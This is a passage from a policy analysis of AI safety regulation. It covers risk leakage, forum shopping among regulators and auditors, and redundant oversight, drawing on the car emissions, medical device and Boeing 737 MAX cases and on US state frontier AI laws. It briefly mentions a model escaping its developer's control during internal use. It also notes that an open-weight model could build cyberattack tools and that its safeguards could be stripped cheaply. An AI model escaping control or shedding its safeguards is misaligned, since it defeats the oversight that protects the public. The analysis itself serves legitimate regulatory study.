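The car mechanism doesn't carry over directly to AI. The four regimes for frontier developers apply to each developer or model separately and set no national total for AI risk. A developer can't use one very safe model to earn permission for a dangerous one, and writing an excellent safety framework for the EU doesn't entitle it to write a worse one for New York. *W* in the formula is therefore close to zero.

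This also makes it easier for better safety methods to help people elsewhere. If a strict rule leads one developer to invent a cheaper safeguard, its competitors can copy it, and there is no national average that would let them relax another safeguard in return. *L* could then be negative, as it is for wind farms.

A shortage of staff or computing power inside a company can act a little like a legal cap, though. Suppose a developer has 40 safety researchers and moves ten of them to preparing reports for a strict regulator. If it can't hire replacements, ten fewer people are looking for dangerous behaviour in its models. Similarly, if computing power is short and the developer keeps a model out of Europe, it could use the computers that would have served Europeans to serve more customers elsewhere. But a company can hire people and buy computers, so these limits are looser than a legal cap.

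A future law could create the same offset in AI as in cars. If Congress capped the total computing power that developers may use for frontier training and let them trade permits, a stricter limit in California would free up permits for developers in Texas to use.

Under the present rules, the main question is how large *L* is. Danger could move to places where a company releases its model first, to the company's own offices, or to models from other developers.

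### Early release elsewhere and longer use inside the company

A company that finds European rules slow or uncertain may release a product in America first, as Google did with Bard. This offsets Europe's gain if the European delay leads the company to release the product earlier in America or promote it more heavily there, in which case *L* is positive. If the company would have released it in America on the same day anyway, Americans face no extra danger, and *L* is zero.

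Longer use inside the company is a more serious possible offset, because many duties apply only when a developer releases a model. Suppose stricter tests delay a release by two months. The public avoids the model's dangers during the delay, but the company's staff and automated agents may keep using it. If the model is likely to help outsiders commit crimes, the delay is probably worthwhile. If the main danger is that the model escapes its developer's control, the extra internal use could cancel much of the gain.

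OpenAI's July attack and September pause show that models can be dangerous before release, but not that safety law kept any model in internal use for longer. Developers also lose sales with each month of delay, so they have a strong reason to finish the tests quickly. A regulator can reduce this offset by applying the same duties to internal use, as the state laws partly do.

### Companies that switch to Chinese models

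Customers can also switch to models from developers that strict regimes don't reach or can't easily control. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

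The committees don't blame American safety laws for the shift to Chinese models, though it could look like an offset caused by those laws. They attribute it to cost, customisation, performance close to that of the best models, and the lack of a competitive American open-weight alternative. In the foreword, the committee chairs describe the Chinese models as "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems".

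The title of the chairs' announcement, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), shows that they wanted to warn companies against using these models. They therefore had a reason to stress the dangers, but no obvious reason to hide any role that safety law played. Three companies are too few to represent all American business, and the committees say that much of the use of these models is hard to track.

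Safety law could still affect prices indirectly, but probably not by much. If a developer with $5 billion in revenue spent $20 million a year complying with all four regimes, passing on the whole cost would raise its prices by 0.4%. A customer that can get a similar model for a fifth of the price would switch even without that increase.

The shift matters even if safety law didn't cause it, because it gives people refused by a strict developer an alternative. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee adds that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand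 dollars' worth of computing.

Zhipu might well have released its model regardless of what American developers did, so the release is not an offset. But it can increase the offset from any rule that makes American models refuse dangerous requests. Suppose such a rule stops 100 would-be attackers among a million users, and 60 of those attackers turn to an open-weight model that is just as useful to them. *L* is then 0.6, and only 40% of the safety gain remains. If the open-weight model is half as useful, *L* is about 0.3. In both cases, the American developer has lost only 60 of its million users, so figures on how many companies or people have switched would hardly show the loss in safety.

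## Choosing the rule, the regulator or the auditor

A company can also weaken a strict rule by choosing who decides whether it has complied, without moving any product or customer. This is forum shopping, or picking the place, regulator, rule or auditor most likely to approve. How much it matters depends largely on how many approvals a product needs.

### One approval or all of them

Suppose five independent assessors each have a 20% chance of mistakenly approving an unsafe product. If the product needs all five approvals, the chance that it gets through is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a single approval opens the whole market, the maker can keep applying until one assessor approves it. The chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

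Requiring approval from every assessor also keeps some safe products off the market. The table includes a safe product that each assessor approves 95% of the time.

| What the maker needs | Chance for the unsafe product | Chance for the safe product |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five approvals | 67% | Almost 100% |
| Approval from one assessor, whom the regulator picks | 20% | 95% |
| All five approvals | 0.03% | 77% |

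A maker who knows which assessor is the most lenient can do better than 67%. Where one approval is enough, that assessor sets the standard for the whole market. Suppose four assessors each pass the unsafe product 5% of the time and the fifth passes it 80% of the time. The average is still 20%, but the maker can go straight to the fifth and have an 80% chance of approval.

A stricter law does little to fix this. If a new law halved each original assessor's error rate to 10%, a maker who could try all five would still succeed 41% of the time, about twice the 20% rate under the old law with one assessor picked by the regulator. If the lenient assessor keeps interpreting the new text the old way, the stricter wording changes nothing for a maker who applies there.

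The number of approvals required matters less when assessors make the same mistakes. If five assessors rely on the same flawed test, they will all pass a product or all fail it. A product with a 20% chance of passing that test therefore has a 20% chance of clearing the process, whether it needs one approval or five.

### Carmakers and national approval authorities

Before selling a new model in the EU, a carmaker needs type approval, a certificate that the model meets the rules. At the time of the Volkswagen scandal, any of 28 national authorities could issue one, and every member state had to recognise it. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) concluded that carmakers were in principle free to choose the authority with the least strict reading of the rules and the lowest fees. All 28 applied the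 same EU law, but their expertise and budgets varied, and they had no effective system for sharing information.

If an authority refused approval, nothing effective stopped the carmaker from applying in another country. The authority had to tell the Commission about the refusal, but the law did not make clear what the Commission should do next. Carmakers also chose the technical service, the organisation that ran or supervised the tests, and could take a model that had failed at one to another. Authorities could challenge the choice of service but very rarely did. In some countries the technical services also sold carmakers advice on how to get approval.

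A stricter country could also do little about a car that a more lenient country had approved, because only the authority that had issued the certificate could effectively withdraw it.

These findings describe what the system allowed but do not establish how often carmakers took advantage of it. The choice of authority also cannot explain most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions, because the gap affected the vast majority of diesel cars and, according to Gieseke and Gerbrandy, no authority or technical service ran any approval test except the standard laboratory one. Like the five assessors, the authorities all relied on the same flawed test, so a carmaker that had needed all 28 approvals would probably have got them.

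The choice may have mattered more for enforcement. Member states disagreed about when the law allowed a car to turn down its emission controls, so the country of approval could affect whether anyone called a device illegal. The European Parliament's summary of findings, *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), notes that member states had withdrawn no approvals after the scandal and that recalls had been voluntary.

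The European Parliament's *Recommendation following the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* called for road tests that cover a wide range of temperatures, speeds and roads. A response by the European Commission (2017) lists Parliament's other main requests, including a new regulation on type approval and stronger EU oversight. That regulation has applied since September 2020 and lets the Commission test cars already on sale, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Carmakers still choose where to apply for approval, but approval by a lenient authority no longer prevents others from acting against a car.

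The road test is the more likely cause of the later fall in diesel emissions, because it changed what a car had to do to pass. The new oversight began only three years after the test, so it is hard to tell whether the oversight reduced emissions further.

### Device makers and private certifiers

The EU gave makers of medical devices a similar choice among private companies. Governments authorised these companies, called notified bodies, to decide whether a device could be marketed, and manufacturers paid them. Cohen (2012), in *Notified bodies*, contrasts this with the United States, where a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, makes that decision. Medindia, a health news site, counted more than 70 notified bodies and quoted an employee of one who said that the bodies differed in how they approached certification.

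In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested these certifiers with an invented metal-on-metal hip replacement, the "Changi TMH". Their reporters based it on a real device that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

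Certifiers in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and it varied its fee according to whether the product passed. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes reporters in a Seoul office block posing as a Chinese device company and discussing a licence to sell the hip across Europe.

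Even if the other 12 certifiers would have rejected the hip, a full certificate from either of these two would have allowed it to be sold throughout the European market. The approvals were provisional, though, and the reporters chose whom to approach, so two out of 14 is not an estimate of how often certifiers fail. The investigation is good evidence that some certifiers would accept a dangerous design, but weaker evidence about real manufacturers, who may have picked certifiers for their speed or expertise.

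British regulators promised a major shake-up within days, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* (2012). The European Commission's proposal for a new law kept the private certifiers. Prescrire, a French journal on medicines, objected that the certifiers' conflicts of interest made them unfit for the job.

The EU went ahead, but the resulting Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes it harder to shop around. A manufacturer may not ask two certifiers to assess the same device at once. It must also tell a new certifier about any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before a decision. In the example with five assessors, the second would know that the first had refused, and would probably look harder.

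The clearest effect so far has been a shortage of certifiers, because they had to qualify again under tougher conditions and too few did so in time. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates, which left some devices on sale for years under approvals from the old system. It is much less clear whether fewer unsafe devices now reach patients.

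### What AI developers can choose

None of the four AI regimes requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so a developer can't look for the most lenient body to certify it. A developer that sells in all four places has to satisfy each enforcer, and a lenient reading by California's attorney general does not bind New York's. This is closer to needing every enforcer's approval than to needing just one, except that the enforcers mostly act after the release.

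Developers still have some narrower choices. The table separates what they could do from what they have done.

| Choice | Who has the last word | What developers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Following a federal rule in place of a state one | The state office | Nothing, because there is no suitable rule yet |
| Picking the auditor in Illinois | The developer, under independence conditions | Nothing, because audits start in 2028 |
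| Signing the EU code, in whole or in part | The European AI Office judges compliance either way | Most large developers signed, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused |
| Moving out of a strict state | The state, while the model still operates there | No clear case |

### Following a federal rule in place of a state one

The equivalence clauses in the three state laws let a developer replace a state duty with a federal one. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds the same basic sequence in all three.

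1. A state office designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and the document must be meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. A developer that prefers the federal rule declares that it will follow it.
3. The state then deems the developer to comply with the matching state duty, but only as far as it meets the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks state law.

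The last step can subject a developer to a stricter duty. For example, a federal agency might publish guidance asking for reports within 48 hours, and California might designate it. If a developer declares that it will follow the guidance and then reports an incident on the third day, it violates California law because its declaration made the guidance binding. The violation occurs even if the guidance carries no federal penalty and California's own 15-day deadline has not passed.

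In California and New York, the office may designate a federal rule but doesn't have to, and it must revoke the designation if the rule stops qualifying. California accepts a federal rule even if it doesn't require developers to send reports to the state, according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack, so state officials could miss incidents they would otherwise hear about. New York's act, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities.

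In Illinois, a federal rule can satisfy the whole act if it requires audits and handles catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act. The agency must designate any rule that qualifies. A suitable rule may take some time to appear, because the Illinois law is more burdensome than the Trump administration appears to want from states, particularly in requiring an audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

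Officials in each state decide which federal rules are good enough before an AI developer can choose one. A carmaker, by contrast, could pick any of 28 authorities without any of them first judging whether the others were strict. If a weak federal rule had a 20% chance of being accepted in each of California, New York and Illinois, and the three states decided independently, it would have a 0.8% chance of being accepted in all three. Officials would probably read one another's reasoning, so the true chance would be higher. If only California accepted the rule, the developer would still have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours.

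The word "substantially" leaves officials room to be lenient, and they may have a reason to be. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has displaced the state ones by implication. A state might therefore accept a slightly weaker federal rule on reporting to protect the rest of its law. The developer can also revoke its declaration, and the clauses set no waiting period, so it could switch between rules as its needs change. It would gain little from switching if the two rules really are equivalent.

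For now this is only an opportunity. The Cal OES page on reporting under the Californian law mentions no designated federal rule, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. But guidance documents count, so a federal agency could start the process without Congress.

The separate Illinois bill that would have let developers rely on EU rules would have given them much more control over the choice. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could meet the publication duties by accepting the EU rules or by signing a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The developer could pick whichever was easier, and the synopsis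 mentions no state office that would first compare them, which makes the bill much closer to the system for cars.

### Hiring the Illinois auditor

Under Illinois's SB 315, a large developer will, from 2028, choose and pay the auditor who checks whether it followed its framework and published its reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

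These conditions would have prevented some of the problems in the older cases. An auditor in Illinois could not base its fee on the result, as the certifier did with the makers of the imaginary hip. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether an auditor may also sell advice to the developer, as some technical services did to carmakers.

Even under these conditions, the auditor still wants to be hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a critical report raises the chance that the developer goes elsewhere next year from 10% to 50%. The report would then cost the auditor an expected $800,000 in next year's fees, even though this year's payment did not depend on the result. The audit section doesn't limit how often a developer may change auditors or require the developer to explain a change. By contrast, a company listed on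 an American stock exchange has to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one.

A developer can't easily hide a finished audit, because it must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It would have to shop for a favorable audit earlier, by interviewing several firms and hiring the one with the loosest interpretation of "substantial" compliance, or by dismissing an auditor before the report was complete. But it has less reason to do so than a carmaker had, since a bad audit does not keep the model off the market.

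Developers may have few auditors to choose from. Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to identify possible auditors before January 2028. People who understand frontier safety well enough to audit it tend to work for the developers or for research groups that already test their models, such as the four groups in OpenAI's voluntary pilot. If a developer paid one of these groups, someone would have to decide whether the group was still independent.

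A shortage of auditors makes it harder to find a lenient one. But demand from rich clients will attract new firms, and a new firm has little reputation to lose. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, puts more trust in reputation. Its *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the group's argument, since the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them.

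California and Virginia have taken steps towards regulating the auditors themselves, as the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on some of these measures, describes:

- California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors.
- California's AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
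- Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in 2027.

California will have a register of auditors but won't require developers to hire one. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the state's law requires only that developers describe how they use third parties. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor but won't keep a register. California's register may still cover some of the auditors hired under the Illinois law, because several frontier developers have their headquarters in California and an auditor who visits them there may need to register. A register can exclude the worst firms, but it would do less to reduce auditors' incentive to please their clients. A state could reduce that incentive by assigning auditors itself.

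### Signing, partly signing or refusing the EU code

Developers have made different choices about the EU code, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

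Meta did not sign the code, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. As METR summarises it, the code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release, and asks for new outside evaluations of a developer's most capable models at least every six months. Meta could offer ten days with a larger team and argue that this was just as thorough. The AI Office, which also supervises the companies that signed, would judge that argument.

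Meta has therefore chosen a different way to comply but, unlike a carmaker, has not chosen a different regulator. It can still benefit, because a company with its own method can design it around what it already does. The AI Office then has to work out whether that method is good enough, whereas for a signatory it has a fixed list to check. But a company that refuses to sign has no agreed method to point to and may have to answer more questions.

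xAI's choice is hard to describe as an escape from safety rules, because the chapter it accepted is the one on safety. Meta's might be one, but its refusal is not evidence that its models are less safe. Meta has retreated from a promise to pause dangerous development, and so have three companies that signed. A better test will come when the AI Office assesses Meta's alternative and either accepts less than the code asks for or doesn't.

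### Moving out of a strict state

Moving its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would do little to free a developer from state AI safety laws if it kept its customers. The New York act would still cover a model that operates even partly in the state, and Illinois uses similar wording for its disclosure statement. To avoid these rules, the developer would also have to stop serving users in New York and Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to keep operating in those two states and California, so it calls the three states' laws a de facto national standard.

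Ignoring a duty could be cheaper than moving. Illinois can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for operating without a current disclosure statement, plus any unpaid fees. This is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though the bad publicity might cost more.

A developer also can't get under the $500 million revenue threshold by putting its model in a small subsidiary, because the threshold counts affiliates' revenue. But a large company that licensed a model from an independent start-up might have far fewer obligations, because it would not have trained the model.

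OpenAI supported the Illinois law, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Supporting a law is easier than obeying it, but a company mainly looking for a lenient regulator would have had little reason to back the only state law that requires an audit.

Relocation could affect staff more than models. According to METR, California's special whistleblower protection for risk staff covers only those based in the state. A developer that moved its safety team to a state without such a law would still have to publish its framework and report incidents to California, but the people most likely to notice a problem would have less protection if they reported it.

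## Several regulators, one national standard or a common minimum

A developer that has to satisfy every regulator can't choose a lenient one, but it has to repeat some work. The repetition improves safety only if one regulator catches a problem that another misses.

### The case for duplicate checks

In a 1969 article on redundancy, or having more parts than a task strictly needs, the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the view, common among reformers, that overlap between government agencies is waste. He described a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau called the airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this explained its reliability.

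Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of hazards, or 200 out of 1,000. A second, independent reviewer who is just as good catches 160 of those, so the pair misses 40, or 4%. A third such reviewer leaves 8. Each extra reviewer adds about the same cost but cuts the remaining errors by four-fifths. Landau took the principle from the mathematician John von Neumann, according to *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. The post contrasts this use of multiple reviewers with a process that has no backups. If that process has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole process works only about 37% of the time.

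Landau also thought that overlap helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes him as writing that with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". He compared a new policy to an experiment, which needs a control. Illinois will require AI audits from 2028 and California won't, but California would be a poor control because the same few developers sell the same models in both states. A model made safer for Illinois would usually be safer in California too.

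The calculation for two reviewers also assumes that they work independently. If each misses a share *p* of hazards, and the second simply copies the first in a share *c* of cases, then

share missed by both = *p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*)

| How often the second reviewer copies the first | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| Half the time | 12% |
| 90% of the time | 18.4% |
| Always | 20% |

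A second reviewer who copies half the time therefore provides only half the benefit of an independent one.

### How extra checkers can fail

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could increase the danger. He objected to relying on extra checkers for three reasons.

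The same mistake can defeat every check at once, and an extra check can itself create a risk. For example, each AI regulator that holds confidential documents about a developer's security is another place they could leak from. If five offices each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the documents in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4.9%.

**Relying on the others.** Each guard may be less careful because someone else is also watching.

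People who feel well protected may take more risks. A developer might release a model sooner because it expects several regulators to have found any serious fault.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested these objections in a computer simulation of a security system with a growing number of guards. Shared causes of failure could make extra guards counterproductive, and guards who relied on one another made this worse. Added risk-taking alone did not make extra guards counterproductive. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't establish how often real guards behave this way.

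Regulators differ from guards, but Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, thought Sagan's points applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. He argued that it is a mistake to treat people like spare machine parts that don't affect one another's performance.

Automated checks can also share a mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite-tracking system that calculated seven figures in two ways and published them if the results agreed. They agreed on all seven, but three were wrong, one by a factor of more than four. The two programs used different languages and data structures but imported the same definitions, which were based on a misreading of the codes in a source catalogue. The first correction contained errors of the same kind, and the new checks missed those too.

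### Foreign regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Several national regulators had approved the aircraft, so the case is a good test of whether overlapping approvals catch errors.

Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The original design could act on a false reading from a single sensor, so an aircraft that Landau might have cited for its redundancy lacked it in a critical place. In both crashes the crew could not fully counter the software's repeated commands.

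America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft first, having delegated many of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, as is common in aviation. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, examined what had gone wrong. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's proposed certification work on it. Boeing had also changed MCAS from a fairly mild system into a much more aggressive one during development without updating all the certification documents.

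The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the aircraft in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. It did not repeat the whole certification, under an agreement with the United States. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency concentrated on new features brought to its attention, such as the engines and cockpit displays, and on differences between European and American rules. MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to it as new or critical. EASA had an interest in explaining its failure this way, but JATR found that the FAA had not understood the system well either.

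Canada also started from the American decision, basing its official data sheet for the aircraft on the FAA's, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents*. Canadian officials approved the aircraft in June 2017 with two papers raising concerns still open. According to both, Boeing had asked for approval that month to meet its delivery commitments. David Turnbull, who directed aircraft certification at Transport Canada, said in a hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca that his department had asked about MCAS in 2016. A member of parliament complained that the department had accepted the explanation without investigating further.

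Brazil came closer to an independent check. ANAC, its aviation regulator, identified differences between the MAX and earlier 737s and required pilots to have MCAS training before the aircraft could operate there. It published its evaluation in January 2018, nine months before the first crash. Training might have helped a crew respond, but it did not correct the design, and the requirement did not protect passengers in Indonesia or Ethiopia.

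The MAX case supports two of Sagan's objections. The regulators depended on the same information from Boeing, and foreign authorities relied heavily on the FAA. The case offers less support for his third objection, that companies take more risks when they feel protected, because the panel's main findings concern communication, staffing and untested assumptions.

The case also contains some evidence for Landau. After the second crash, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review and identified a wiring fault that could have moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots. In EASA's simulator sessions, some failures had different effects from those in Boeing's documents. However, EASA had far more time than in a normal approval, and it knew from the crashes where to start looking.

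Bloomberg's *Europe Pledges Full Scrutiny of US Jets as Max Signoff Nears* (2021) reports that EASA had been reducing its involvement in aircraft approved by the FAA but afterwards reversed this, according to its director, Patrick Ky. The reversal means more duplicate work for manufacturers, which the earlier agreement was partly meant to avoid.

### How independent the AI regimes are

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share one template, including the definition of a reportable incident. If California's attorney general overlooks a developer's broken promise, New York's may notice it. But enforcement by several states can't fill a gap in the definition they share. For example, none of the three laws requires developers to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody.

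As a rough example, suppose developers have 1,000 serious incidents, the shared definition leaves out 100 of them, and each state office overlooks 10% of the 900 that the definition covers.

| Regulators | Incidents that nobody catches |
|---|---|
| One state | 190 |
| Three states with the same definition | About 101 |
| Three states and a fourth regulator with a wider definition | About 28 |

The second and third states catch almost every incident that the first overlooks, but none of the 100 incidents outside their shared definition. The fourth regulator also overlooks 10% of the incidents it covers, but its definition includes 80 of those 100, so it catches 72 more. A fourth state using the same definition as the first three would add at most one.

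The EU code is the nearest real equivalent to the fourth regulator because of its wider definitions and outside evaluators. But the AI Office and the American states still depend heavily on what developers tell them. A developer that fails to recognise a danger may leave it out of every report, just as foreign regulators heard too little about MCAS.

The Illinois audit could add separate information, but it could also lead other regulators to do less. Officials in California might reasonably assume that an auditor has checked a developer's framework, and so spend their time elsewhere. If the audit was only procedural, nobody would have examined whether the framework was adequate.

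Sharing a template has advantages too. States that copy a mistake can also copy its correction, and a company can prepare for all three laws at once. But the similarity that saves the developer work also makes the overlap less useful, because complying with three nearly identical laws reveals few dangers that complying with one would miss. Complying with a different regime takes more work but is more likely to reveal new dangers.

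### A ceiling, a floor or mutual recognition

Congress could replace the state rules or build on them. A national rule could be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. Under mutual recognition, each regulator accepts a company's compliance with another regulator's rule.

If a company obeying the state rule may do anything in P(S), and one obeying the national rule may do anything in P(F), the three arrangements permit the following:

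- **Ceiling:** P(F)
- **Floor:** P(F) ∩ P(S), or only what both rules permit
- **Mutual recognition, if the company may choose:** P(F) ∪ P(S), or whatever either rule permits

Suppose a state requires a report within 72 hours when a model causes a death, but has no rule on the theft of model weights. A new federal rule requires a report of either event within five days.

| Arrangement | Death | Stolen weights |
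|---|---|---|
| State rule alone | 72 hours | No duty |
| Federal ceiling | 5 days | 5 days |
| Federal floor | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Mutual recognition, company chooses the state rule | 72 hours | No duty |
| Mutual recognition, company chooses the federal rule | 5 days | 5 days |

If the federal rule is the same, a floor, which states can add to, requires at least as much as a ceiling, which they can't. But Congress might not pass the same rule in both cases, because companies may accept a demanding federal law in return for uniformity and oppose it if states can add to it. A ceiling that required independent tests before release could protect people better than a floor that required only a published policy, especially in the 47 states without a law based on this template.

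The main danger of a ceiling is that only Congress can correct it. If the federal definition leaves out an important kind of incident, no state can add it. Landau's argument for competing strategies applies most strongly where nobody yet knows which safeguards work, as with frontier AI. A ceiling would be less dangerous if it expired or if a regulator could update it.

Mutual recognition saves the most work but requires the most trust between regulators. It can do little harm if the regulators are equally good and would find the same faults. But it let European carmakers choose their approval authority, and with the 737 MAX, a more limited form of reliance let one weak review influence several others. The equivalence clauses in the state AI laws carry less of this risk because state officials judge the federal rule first.

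### Who wants a single rule, and why

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 called for a national framework that would override conflicting state AI laws. It argued that different state rules burden companies, particularly start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state laws in court, but it could not override those laws by itself.

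The argument about borders is strong for frontier models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California law can affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. Some tests also need classified knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons, which federal agencies have and states lack. The concern about start-ups is less persuasive here, because most duties in the three state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is more persuasive against laws that regulate how smaller businesses use AI.

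With "reverse federalism," OpenAI seeks uniform rules through matching state laws. This produces binding rules without waiting for Congress, and it makes a later federal law easier to write because companies will already be following a common template. But states that copy the template also copy its gaps, some of which OpenAI has since asked California to fill.

Anthropic has long preferred a federal standard based on transparency, and it supported SB 53 while Congress had not acted. One argument for such a standard is that it is too early to write detailed technical rules into law. A single federal standard would also make companies' disclosures easier to compare.

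In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill then before Congress. He argued that Anthropic's bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim edits *Transformer*, a newsletter that favours strong AI regulation, and the bill was only a discussion draft. Still, if he is right about its effect, the proposal would do more than add transparency to existing powers.

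State legislators can point out that they have acted while Congress has not. Governors signed all three frontier laws between September 2025 and July 2026. States can also learn from one another's choices. New York dropped its audit requirement, and Illinois adopted one a few months later. Illinois could not have done so if a national standard barring stricter state rules had already been in force.

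Safety groups mostly want a common minimum that states can exceed. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked that the government, not companies, set binding safety standards, that independent experts evaluate advanced models, and that states remain free to go further (ARI, 2026). The first request addresses a weakness in the state laws, which let developers choose most of their own commitments. A common minimum would not simplify companies' work, but the groups think that replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones would be worse.

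### Compliance work and safety work

Supporters of a single rule also argue that compliance takes staff away from safety work. This is plausible because few people understand frontier models well enough to do either job, so reformatting a report can take up a week that a researcher would have spent testing a model.

There appear to be no public measurements of the size of this effect. Developers don't publish how many hours their safety staff spend on each law, or what those staff would otherwise do. A count of compliance hours would not be enough, because some of them go to useful safety work. They can include testing a model for dangerous abilities, which is valuable even if a regulator requires it, as well as filing the same information on two forms, which probably isn't.

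The number of laws is also a poor measure of how much work compliance takes. Suppose a developer needs ten staff-years to comply with the first state law and half a staff-year for each of two near-copies. Replacing all three with an equally demanding federal law would save one staff-year out of 11. A less demanding federal law would save more, but partly by dropping safeguards. A federal law also could not remove the EU's rules, which differ more from the state laws and so probably need more separate work.

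New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. A developer could measure their effect by recording how much time its safety staff spend on testing, reporting and legal review in the months before and after that date. If testing fell while reporting rose, that would be evidence that reporting takes time away from testing. The results would be more convincing if an outsider checked them, since developers have an interest in showing that the burden is high.

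### The federal proposals

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) quotes Obernolte calling it a step towards "a clear federal framework". The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

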